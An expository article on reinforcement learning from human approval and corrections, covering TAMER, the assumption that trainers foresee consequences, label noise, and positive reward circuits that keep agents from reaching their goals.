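# Human corrections as noisy labels in reinforcement learning, and the assumption that trainers foresee the consequences of each action

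## What a person's comment on an action can mean to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Usually a programmer defines the reward in advance as a score or formula. In interactive versions, a human trainer does some or all of the teaching by watching the agent act and telling it that an action was good or bad, or how the action should have been different. Many methods treat each comment as the correct answer for the situation it refers to and train the agent to reproduce it, while allowing for occasional mistakes by the trainer. These methods have to assume what the trainer meant, since "good" alone can mean several things.

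### States, actions and values

For a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat, the *state* is everything that bears on its next move, including where it is, how full its battery is and which rooms it has already cleaned. An *action* is a move it can make in that state, such as turning left or right at a doorway. A state and the action the robot took in it form a *state-action pair*. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number it receives after each action, such as the grams of dust it has just picked up.

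Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor*, gamma (γ), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less: a reward one step away counts γ times its size, a reward two steps away γ² times. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The *action value*, Q, is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking an action and then following a given policy. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, write it as

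Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there under the policy.

Now put the robot in a hallway. Action L takes it left over a clean floor, for a reward of 0, into a kitchen where the next step yields 10. Action R takes it right, to a corner with 2 grams of dust and nothing beyond. With γ = 0.9, L is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R is worth 2. With γ = 0 they are worth 0 and 2, and the order flips. (The tipping point is γ = 0.2.)

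The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value the agent's current policy achieves in that state. A robot that turns left or right on a coin toss averages 5.5 in the hallway, so L has an advantage of 3.5 and R of −3.5. Once the robot always turns left, its average is 9, so L has an advantage of 0 and R of −7, even though the values of the two actions are the same as before.

### Comments, corrections and labels

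Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a person communicates without doing the task, which excludes demonstrations. *General advice* does not depend on when the trainer gives it, which is usually before learning starts. It can be a constraint, such as staying off the balcony, or an if-then rule. The meaning of *contextual advice* depends partly on the state in which the trainer gives it. Contextual advice covers guidance, which is about future actions, and feedback, which is about past ones.

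Feedback can be evaluative or corrective. *Evaluative feedback* grades the action, with a number between −1 and 1, with "correct" or "wrong", or with just a "bravo" when things go well. *Corrective feedback* implies that the action was wrong and adds how it should have been different. Researchers differ slightly on whether a correction has to show the right action or only a better one. Najar and Chetouani say it informs the agent about the correct action. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it more loosely, as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, whether the person specifies a better action or pushes a robot's arm into place. A learner that copies the corrected action as the right answer relies on the stronger definition. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts comparisons, in which a person says which of two attempts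 was better, as evaluative because they contain no instruction.

The usefulness of each kind of comment depends on the actions available. Where actions are *discrete*, the agent picks from a list, like the buttons of a video game. If the list has only L and R, "wrong" after R gives the robot as much information as a correction would. If it has ten actions, "wrong" leaves nine candidates. Where actions are *continuous*, such as a wheel speed or the angle of a joint, "wrong" rules out only one value, and the agent may never try exactly that value again. A correction helps more there, even if it gives only a direction, such as "more" or "less". But corrections take more design work. Najar and Chetouani point out that the designer has to decide in advance which signal stands for which change of action, whereas a good/bad button works for any task.

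Both kinds of feedback can be used for *supervised learning*, in which a program is trained on inputs paired with *labels*, the outputs it should learn to predict. For evaluative feedback, the input is a state-action pair and the label is the grade, while for corrective feedback, the input is the state and the label is the action the trainer wanted. Mistakes in the labels are called label noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes three types. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same fixed probability. Class-conditional noise occurs at a rate that depends on the true label, as when a trainer who hates saying "bad" mislabels bad actions more often than good ones. Instance-dependent noise varies from one example to the next, with more errors on hard examples than on easy ones.

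### Three readings of one "good"

The robot turns left and the trainer presses "good". Designers have taken that press in at least three ways.

A person's comment, given as a button press, may be a reward like the one the agent gets for dust. The agent should then maximise the discounted sum of all future presses, so a press also counts towards the earlier actions that led to it. Najar and Chetouani call this reward shaping. If the task already has a reward R, the agent adds the human reward to it.

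The comment may instead measure the action's long-run value. On this reading, the trainer has already added up the later consequences and presses the button to rate how good it is to go left overall. The agent fits a function, called a *human reward model*, to the trainer's signals, and in each state takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It adds nothing from later steps, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Najar and Chetouani cite Dorigo and Colombetti's 1994 robot training as an early example; TAMER, from 2008, made the approach widely known.

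The press could instead be a vote that left is the right action here. Its size then carries no information, and the agent should choose the action most likely to be right given the votes so far. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) remark in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that if trainers never contradicted themselves, the agent could adopt every action the trainer confirmed and drop the rest.

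*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes a four-year-old who gets stickers for using the toilet. The stickers can work as an incentive, because she loves stickers and will want more, or as a message that she did the right thing. The paper formalises the first reading as a reward-maximising learner, which picks the action with the greatest discounted sum of future feedback, and the second as an "action-feedback" learner, which picks the action that the feedback marks as correct. When the discount factor γ is 0, the first learner ignores future feedback and the two behave alike.

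The value and vote readings are easy to confuse because both have the agent immediately take the best-rated action. They differ when the signal has to be weighed against something else, because only a value, such as a 9, can be put on the same scale as grams of dust. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these methods. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists TAMER under reward and Advise, a voting method, under policy labels. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) moves TAMER to value and Advise to reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) instead distinguishes signals that add to the task's reward, signals that replace it, and guidance that only accompanies it.

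The hallway example shows why the choice matters. Suppose first that the trainer gives exact numbers after every step, rating either the immediate effect alone or the immediate effect plus what it leads to.

| What the trainer rates | Ratings after L | Rating after R | Agent adds ratings up (γ = 0.9) | Agent takes the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect only | 0, then 10 | 2 | 9 against 2: goes left | 0 against 2: goes right |
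| Effect and consequences | 9, then 10 | 2 | 18 against 2: goes left | 9 against 2: goes left |

An agent that adds up ratings can learn from a trainer who doesn't look ahead, as long as the trainer is still there to rate the kitchen. If the trainer does look ahead, the agent counts the kitchen twice, because the rating of the earlier action already includes it. This is harmless in this example but can cause problems in others. An agent that chooses the action with the higher rating depends entirely on the trainer having looked ahead.

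Most trainers, though, give feedback with a button rather than in grams. A far-sighted trainer approves L and disapproves R. A trainer who sees only the immediate effect approves R, and a supervised learner copies either trainer equally well. With the second trainer, summing the feedback no longer leads the robot to go left. If L earns −1 and the kitchen then earns +1, discounted to 0.9, going left totals −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, while going right earns +1.

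Adding up scores leads to the same policies as taking the highest score directly if the best action scores exactly 0 in every state, because the best obtainable sum from any state is then also 0. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved this for any γ in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They assumed that people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour reflect how far each action falls short of the best one available. On that scale L scores 0 and R scores −7. Scores that a program learns from limited data will miss 0 by some margin, and when they are added up, the errors can accumulate along paths that loop back to their start. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend taking the highest score directly, which also saves computation. A trainer's "good" puts the best action further from 0, at +1.

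Trainers sometimes use feedback in ways that fit none of the three meanings. When they can only rate actions as good or bad, they also use the ratings to steer what the agent does next, according to studies by Thomaz and Breazeal that Najar and Chetouani review. Learning improved significantly once trainers had a separate channel for guidance. Learning generally suffers when feedback is not the kind the method assumes. In experiments with artificial feedback that Zhang and colleagues report, a method's convergence depended critically on this match.

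### Foresight and consistency

Treating a comment as a label on a state-action pair makes two assumptions. The *foresight assumption* is that the trainer's judgement of an action already accounts for its later consequences. The *consistency assumption* is that the same action in the same state gets the same judgement, apart from random errors. Neither implies the other. For example, a trainer who approves an action every time it is taken in a given state is consistent, even if they haven't foreseen its consequences.

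Foresight also requires the right assumption about how the robot will act later. L is worth 9 only if the robot cleans the kitchen when it gets there. An untrained robot that does this with probability p collects 9p on average by going left, so if p is below 2/9, about 22%, it would collect more dust by going right. A trainer who approves L anyway is judging it as the first step of the behaviour they eventually want. Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER this way, with feedback roughly corresponding to the action's value under the policy the trainer has in mind, regardless of the agent's own policy. That value is often the better target for teaching, but it differs from the action's value under the agent's current policy.

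Some recent work deliberately relies on the overseer's foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for training advanced AI systems, has the agent maximise only the reward for its next action. That reward is the sum of the action's immediate effect and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the hallway, the overseer would have to contribute 9 for L and 0 for R, giving totals of 9 and 2. The overseer therefore supplies all the planning that training rewards, and needs, in the words of the follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), "access to longer-horizon information than the agent".

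Farquhar and colleagues also tested how accurate the overseer's estimate has to be, in a small grid world where the agent pushes a block into a hole. They used the correct values of the desired behaviour as the overseer's approval, then added noise. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimise more steps ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some number of steps gave good results. This is encouraging for imprecise overseers. It has less bearing on an overseer who leaves the kitchen out of the estimate altogether, because the experiment added noise to values that were already correct.

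Zhang and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pilarski and colleagues in which the trainer gave an agent rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful policies while the feedback was consistent, and worse policies as the feedback became less consistent. That agent added up its rewards, so the assumption of consistency is not limited to methods that treat feedback as labels.

A lapse of attention and a failure of foresight both put a wrong label on L, and a supervised learner treats both labels the same way. Collecting more labels corrects the first kind of error but not the second. If an attentive, far-sighted trainer presses the wrong button one time in five, the majority of five judgements of L is right with a probability of 94%, and the majority of fifteen with a probability of more than 99%. A trainer who never thinks of the kitchen gives the wrong label every time, and each repetition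 makes the learner more confident in it.

The theory of label noise has an exact version of this. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states a standard condition that, for every input, the probability that a truly good example is labeled "bad" plus the probability that a truly bad one is labeled "good" must be less than 1. For L in the hallway the first probability is 1, so the condition fails. If the hallway is one of twenty equally common situations and the trainer judges the other nineteen perfectly, 95% of the labels are right, but the robot still turns the wrong way in the hallway every time.

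Methods for learning from noisy labels can fail when errors are concentrated in misleading cases. Islam and colleagues produced label errors by degrading the inputs, for instance lowering the contrast of a photograph until a dog looks like a black cat. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable noise levels when the errors came from unreliable raters. The tasks were image and table classification, with no agent acting in a world, but a trainer's blind spot also produces errors concentrated in misleading situations.

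Methods that estimate a trainer's reliability often combine the two faults into one number. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on Advise, defines a consistency level C as the probability that the trainer gives "the right (consistent) feedback". If a trainer's only errors are lapses, the right feedback is also the consistent feedback, and asking the trainer the same question twice would give some idea of C. But the trainer who always approves R would get a perfect score on that test, because it doesn't detect the other fault.

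## TAMER: approval as a label on the last action

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) trains an agent using only a person's approval and disapproval. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It never receives the task's own reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

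Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had the agent pursue only immediate approval because they assumed the trainer was "already taking each action's long-term implications into account". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, then wrote that "a trainer can directly label behavior", which makes learning from the trainer a supervised problem.

The appeal of this assumption is clearest in a game like checkers. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets no reward until the game ends, and then faces the *credit assignment* problem of working out which moves deserve credit or blame. A trainer who knows the game can disapprove of a bad move at once, even if it doesn't immediately lose a piece. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, use this example and present the idea as a conjecture they had not tested.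 They suppose only that feedback is closer to an action's long-term value than to its immediate effect, not that trainers compute discounted sums in their heads.

### The algorithm

The agent describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers called *features*, f. In the simplest version, the human reward model Ĥ multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The agent then repeats the following loop at every time step:

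1. Read the trainer's signal h since the previous step. In the Tetris experiments, trainers could press a key several times to make the signal stronger.
2. If h is 0, skip to line 5.
3. Compute the prediction error for the previous action, which is h − Ĥ(s, a).
4. Change each weight by α × error × feature, where α is a small number called the step size.
5. Observe the new state, predict the signal for every available action and take the action with the highest prediction.

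Suppose a Tetris agent has two features, which are the number of holes a placement adds (a hole is an empty cell with a block above it) and the number of rows it adds to the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.01. The agent drops a piece that adds two holes and one row, and the trainer presses "bad" once, which counts as −1. The agent had predicted 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02, and the weight for height becomes −0.01. The agent now predicts −0.05 for another placement that adds two holes and one row, but only −0.01 for one that adds a row and no holes. It will prefer the placement without holes even though the trainer has never commented on one.

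The agent skips the update when the trainer is silent because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well. Treating silence as a label of 0 would slowly erase what the agent had learned from earlier approval.

An agent that always takes the top-rated action doesn't deliberately experiment, which reinforcement learning agents usually need to do. Knox and Stone found that their agents explored enough anyway. When an agent does something bad, the trainer disapproves until the predicted approval for that action falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone note an exception for actions that the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. In the hallway from the previous section, a trainer who never thinks of the kitchen approves of R (right, towards 2 grams of dust), and the robot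 may never try L (left, towards the kitchen's 10). The trainer's lack of foresight can therefore also keep the robot from the experience that would reveal the mistake.

### Why this is reinforcement learning with γ = 0

Sarsa is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns action values from experience. After each step, it compares its estimate Q(s, a) with the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state-action pair:

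error = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Setting γ = 0 removes the middle term, and replacing r with the trainer's signal h leaves h − Q(s, a), the same error that TAMER computes in line 3. Knox and Stone published instructions for this conversion as a supplement to the 2009 paper. Their instructions also include turning off random exploration, skipping updates when the trainer is silent, and removing *eligibility traces*, which spread each error over earlier steps.

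Bahrpeyma places TAMER among the methods whose signals replace the task's reward, but Knox and Stone said that the trainer's signal was not an exact replacement. They reasoned that the signal already determines the right action in each state and that adding up future signals would waste computation.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that when the agent looks no further than the next signal, the trainer has to teach it the correct action in each situation, such as turning left at a certain corner. If the agent could plan ahead, the trainer might only need to mark the destination as good. Knox and Stone later tested higher discount factors for this reason.

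### Only the order of the actions has to be right

The agent can behave exactly as the trainer wants even if its predictions are far from the trainer's actual signals. Writing H for the signal the trainer would give, Knox and Stone state the condition as

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If the model ranks every pair of actions in every state as the trainer would, the action with the highest predicted approval is always the one the trainer prefers. Correct ranking matters in practice because the agent learns from few signals and changes its weights only slightly each time, so its predictions may never reach the right size.

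The same reasoning links the trainer's signals to the task. Let Q* be the value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. In the hallway, Q* is 9 for L and 2 for R. Signals of +1 and −1 lead the robot left, as do predictions of 0.03 and −0.01, because both pairs rank L above R, even though none of these numbers is a correct value in grams. The agent only needs the best action to rank first, since it never takes the others.

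Random errors often leave the order of the actions unchanged. If a far-sighted trainer presses the wrong key one time in five, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for L and −0.6 for R. L has the higher average as long as the trainer is wrong less than half the time.

The comparison is also limited to actions within one state. Knox, Fasel and Stone found no appreciable learning when they modelled the trainer's signal as a function of the state alone. For that to work, the trainer would have to rank all the states correctly through the signals, and Tetris has more than 2²⁰⁰ states on a board of 10 by 20 cells. When the agent models state-action pairs, the trainer only has to rank the best action highest in each state.

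Knox, Fasel and Stone also observed that trainers usually don't have one exact policy in mind but accept any that is good enough. If a trainer gives two acceptable actions the same "good" label, the agent can't tell from the labels which is better and may settle on the worse one. How much this reduces performance depends on the difference between the actions' true values.

### How much inaccurate values can cost

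Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage from wrong estimates, refining an earlier result by Bertsekas. Suppose an agent's estimate of every action value is within ε of Q*, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Then, from any state, its expected discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

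2ε / (1 − γ)

Let a be the best action in some state and b the one the agent takes. The agent's estimate for a is at least Q*(a) − ε, and its estimate for b is at most Q*(b) + ε. Since the agent chose b, its estimate for b must be at least as high as its estimate for a, so b is worse than a by no more than 2ε. The agent can make another such mistake at the next step, where it counts γ times as much, and another after that. The total loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

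Here γ is the task's discount factor, which sets how much weight later dust gets in measurements of the robot's performance. TAMER still uses a discount factor of 0 when it picks an action. With an ε of 1 gram, the bound is 20 grams at γ = 0.9 and 200 grams at γ = 0.99.

Losses can reach the bound. Suppose a robot can collect either 2 grams or nothing at every step, forever. If it underrates the better action by 1 gram and overrates the other by 1 gram, the two are tied. A robot that always breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2 grams per step, a discounted total of 20 grams at γ = 0.9. In the hallway, however, errors of 1 gram do no harm, because L and R are 7 grams apart.

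The bound can apply to button presses even though they are not measured in grams. The formula 5.5 + 3.5h converts the presses +1 and −1 into exactly 9 and 2 without changing the robot's choice. So ε only has to be small after some conversion that preserves the order of the actions in each state. If the trainer prefers R, no such conversion makes ε small. Any two numbers that put R above L differ from at least one of the true values by more than 3.5 grams, which pushes the bound above 70 grams, while the robot's actual loss from the hallway is 7.

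*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) restates the result with ε explicitly defined as the largest error over all state-action pairs. A large error in one room therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole flat, however well the trainer judges actions in the other rooms.

Singh and Yee caution that nobody can compute ε in practice without already knowing the optimal values. They also caution that a small loss doesn't necessarily mean the agent nearly succeeded. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the only reward is 10 points at a goal twenty steps away, an agent that never reaches the goal loses about 0.00001 points.

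### Which action a keypress refers to

In Tetris, the trainer can comment on each placement before the next one is complete. Knox and Stone judged that a person can label individual actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. For fast tasks, they spread each signal over recent steps according to how long people take to react.

Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to one state-action pair and choose a probability distribution for the delay between the action and the trainer's keypress. Each step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is the area under the distribution over the period when that step took place. They give no credit for delays under 0.2 seconds, a cutoff based on William Hockley's 1984 study of how fast people respond in visual searches.

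For a simulated car with steps of about 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key exactly as a step ends, the last four steps get these credits:

| Step | Time before the keypress | Part between 200 and 600 ms | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 150 ms | 0 ms | 0 |
| Second latest | 150 to 300 ms | 100 ms | 100/400 = 0.25 |
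| Third latest | 300 to 450 ms | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 450 to 600 ms | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |

The agent multiplies the features of each step by that step's credit, adds up the results, and uses the sum in place of f in the update. Suppose the car accelerated left during the two oldest steps and right during the two latest, and the trainer pressed "bad" because of the left turn. Left has a total credit of 0.75 and right 0.25. If all weights were 0 before the update and the car's position hardly changed, the prediction for left drops three times as far as the prediction for right. The prediction for right still drops, so part of the label goes to the wrong action even though the trainer made no mistake. Feedback at other moments, when the actions fall in a different order, can correct this.

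Timing caused more trouble on a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi five behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it. Nexi took a moment to start each new action, so TAMER could credit the trainer's feedback to the wrong one. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see it. Sessions failed even more often because the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras without the trainer noticing. Nexi then acted on the object's outdated position while the trainer judged its behaviour by the real one, until the researchers added an alarm. Nearly all the failed sessions came from such mismatches between what the robot was doing and what the trainer believed it was doing. The only trainer was Knox, who knew the algorithm well, so other people might have had more trouble.

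Some feedback comes before the action it refers to. A dog owner shouts "no" when the dog stares at a cupcake, to stop it from eating the cupcake. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded empty bowls or trays that the agent had not yet touched. TAMER's delay distribution covers only past actions, so TAMER would attach such a signal to whatever the agent had just done. Knox and Stone dealt with this by telling trainers not to give feedback on actions that hadn't happened yet.

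### The first experiments

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece should land, and a subroutine handled the moves and rotations. Nobody told the trainers about the agent's features or learning method. After two practice runs, they trained a fresh agent, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by its third game. The 2009 paper compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own score.

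| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster but reached a much lower final score. The three games don't include the trainers' practice. The gap between the best scores has since grown. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Gabillon and colleagues reached 51 million lines in 2013 with a method that learned from the game itself.

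Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm, with its small, constant step size, and the simple model limited the agent. A weighted sum of features might express an excellent Tetris policy but be too crude to predict a trainer's signals. The trainers' foresight may also have limited the agent, since a person who can't tell a good placement from an excellent one can't teach the difference. The experiment didn't measure how well the signals matched the placements' long-term values. The algorithm was probably at least part of the problem, since Knox and Stone reported in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010) that an improved version performed "anecdotally five to ten times as high".

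The second task, mountain car, tests foresight more directly. A car sits in a valley between two hills, and it is too weak to drive straight up to the goal on the right. It has to roll back and forth to gain momentum, so driving away from the goal is often the correct action. A trainer who judged each action by whether it brought the car closer to the goal would teach it to stay in the valley.

Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts. Knox and Stone compared the second and third agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the short-run version throughout and the long-run version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about even. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse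 than the long-run version. Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

These trainers had help with the foresight TAMER requires. Those with a background in artificial intelligence were told to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a nearly optimal strategy, and to pay attention to exactly when it should change direction. The results show that people who have worked out a task can pass on what they know using two keys, but are weaker evidence that people still working it out would give equally good labels.

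### Moving standards, hidden behaviour and delayed results

Knox and Stone expected trainers to become stricter as the agent improved. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall might first reward it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching the circle. The same action then gets different judgements at different times, which violates the consistency assumption. They had not studied this experimentally, but they cited Cobot, a software agent in an online community. Its users gave it less feedback over time, even though it was learning to do what they preferred.

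Their remedy was a learner that gives more weight to recent signals. A constant step size does this automatically, but slowly if the steps are small. With a single feature equal to 1 and a step size of 0.01, it takes 69 new signals to halve the influence of an old estimate. With a step size of 0.1 it takes only seven, but the agent also reacts more strongly to each accidental keypress.

If a trainer becomes stricter about every action in a state by the same amount, the order of the true signals stays the same. But the agent compares predictions that it learned at different times. A clumsy action that earned two presses of "good" early on can keep a higher predicted rating than a better action that earned only one later. The agent will then repeat the clumsy action until the trainer disapproves of it enough to restore the order. Withholding praise, as the dog trainer does, has no effect, because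 TAMER doesn't update when the trainer is silent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from live ratings, reduces the problem by converting the ratings into comparisons between actions that the trainer rated within a short period, when the standards were probably similar.

Knox and Stone left open how to adapt TAMER to tasks in which the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. If the robot vacuum cleaner disappears behind a door, the trainer can't label what it does there. If the trainer can see the robot but doesn't know that the kitchen is dirty, the trainer will say "good" only after the robot arrives. With a delay distribution that ends at 0.6 seconds, a left turn made five seconds earlier gets no credit. The trainer can approve the turn itself on the next trip if the robot turns left again.

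## What happens when approval is added up as reward

TAMER's discount factor of 0 relies on the assumption that trainers foresee the consequences of each action. If trainers instead give approval the way a programmer gives reward, an agent should do better by maximizing the total approval it expects to receive. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) compared the two approaches by having people train agents with different discount factors.

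Earlier projects had already tended to use low discount factors (γ). When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found six projects that summed human reward, with γ at 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99. In Pilarski's project, which used 0.99, the agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its size. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern.

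### VI-TAMER

To vary γ, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's human reward model Ĥ but chooses actions by *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The agent needs a map that shows where each action leads. It stores a value V for every state, starting at 0, and keeps recalculating each one:

V(s) ← the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γ V(s′) among the available actions

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. When γ = 0, it chooses actions as TAMER does.

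Suppose the trainer of the robot vacuum cleaner approves only of cleaning the kitchen, so Ĥ predicts 1 for that action and 0 for everything else. The first calculation gives the kitchen a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, the next calculation gives turning left in the hallway a value of 0.99 and turning right a value of 0. The robot turns left even though the trainer has never commented on that turn. With γ = 0, both turns have a value of 0.

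In the experiments, VI-TAMER recalculated every value about 40 times between moves, so the agent acted almost optimally according to the feedback so far. If it still failed at the task, Knox and Stone could attribute the failure to the goal of maximising summed approval rather than to poor planning. Unlike the original TAMER, this version updated its reward model even when the trainer was silent, so silence counted as a label of 0.

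### Positive circuits

Adding up approval can go wrong when the task ends at a goal, because the approval ends there too. An agent may collect more by staying away from the goal. Knox and Stone call a loop of actions a *positive circuit* if it brings the agent back to its starting point with more approval than disapproval. An agent that earns an average of 0.5 per step on such a loop, and repeats it forever, expects a total of

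0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

The discounted total reward from repeating the loop forever is 50 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, 5 when it is 0.9 and about 1.7 when it is 0.7. At γ = 1, the total grows without limit. If an agent on this loop is one step from the goal and γ is 0.99, it will finish the task only if it expects about 50 presses of "good" for the last step, whereas two presses are enough at γ = 0.7.

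Even a careful trainer can create such a loop. Ĥ starts at 0, so it predicts roughly 0 for actions the trainer has never seen. If the trainer has approved a step forward and the agent has never stepped back, going forward and back repeatedly appears to earn 1, 0, 1, 0, which averages 0.5 per step. The loop earns nothing once the trainer has disapproved of the step back as strongly as they approved of the step forward. But if they press "good" twice for each step forward and "bad" once for each step back, the loop averages 0.5 per step again.

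Researchers had encountered the same problem with programmed rewards in the 1990s. Knox and Stone argued that human trainers are especially likely to cause it because they praise more than they criticise. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also looked at 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them on mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines per game, yet their trainers gave more praise than criticism.

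### Old feedback with new discount factors

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, first looked for positive circuits in the mountain car data. They froze the reward models from the 19 trainers' last sessions. A reinforcement learning agent then practised for 4,000 attempts with each model as its only source of reward, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

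At γ = 1, the car never reached the goal during the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were driving in circles. With every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents had learned to maximise approval, but doing so kept them from finishing the task. Many did well early in practice and got worse once they had found a loop.

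These trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0. Knox and Stone suspected that people adapt their feedback to the agent they are training and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. Testing this required live training at each discount factor.

### Training a robot to find water

In the live experiment, held online, participants taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They first steered the robot to the water three times and then had a practice training session. In the real session, they gave feedback with two keys, as TAMER's trainers had. Training ended after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

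Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors (γ). After they removed incomplete or unsuitable records, 42 trainers remained: 10 at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. All 10 agents at γ = 0 reached the water five times, compared with 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. These success counts follow from the group sizes and the reported p-values. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not at γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). The groups were too small to establish whether looking a few steps ahead does any harm.

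After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, so an agent that maximised the approval those models predict with γ = 1 would never reach the water. The seven models without circuits all came from trainers who had worked with discount factors of 0.7 or more. All ten trainers at γ = 0 had therefore created circuits, but their agents still succeeded because they never added up the approval around a loop.

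Two-thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment. All the trainers at γ = 0 did, but most at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that did. A trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only" the punishment key worked. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still created positive circuits, and the seven who avoided them all gave at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward.

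### Whether trainers learn to avoid the loops

People teaching a virtual dog produced similar loops. Ho and colleagues asked 39 participants to train dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. They rated individual steps on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). One loop followed the path almost to the house, cut through the flowerbeds and returned to the start. It included two steps that deserved punishment and four that deserved praise, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. The average total was +1.20.

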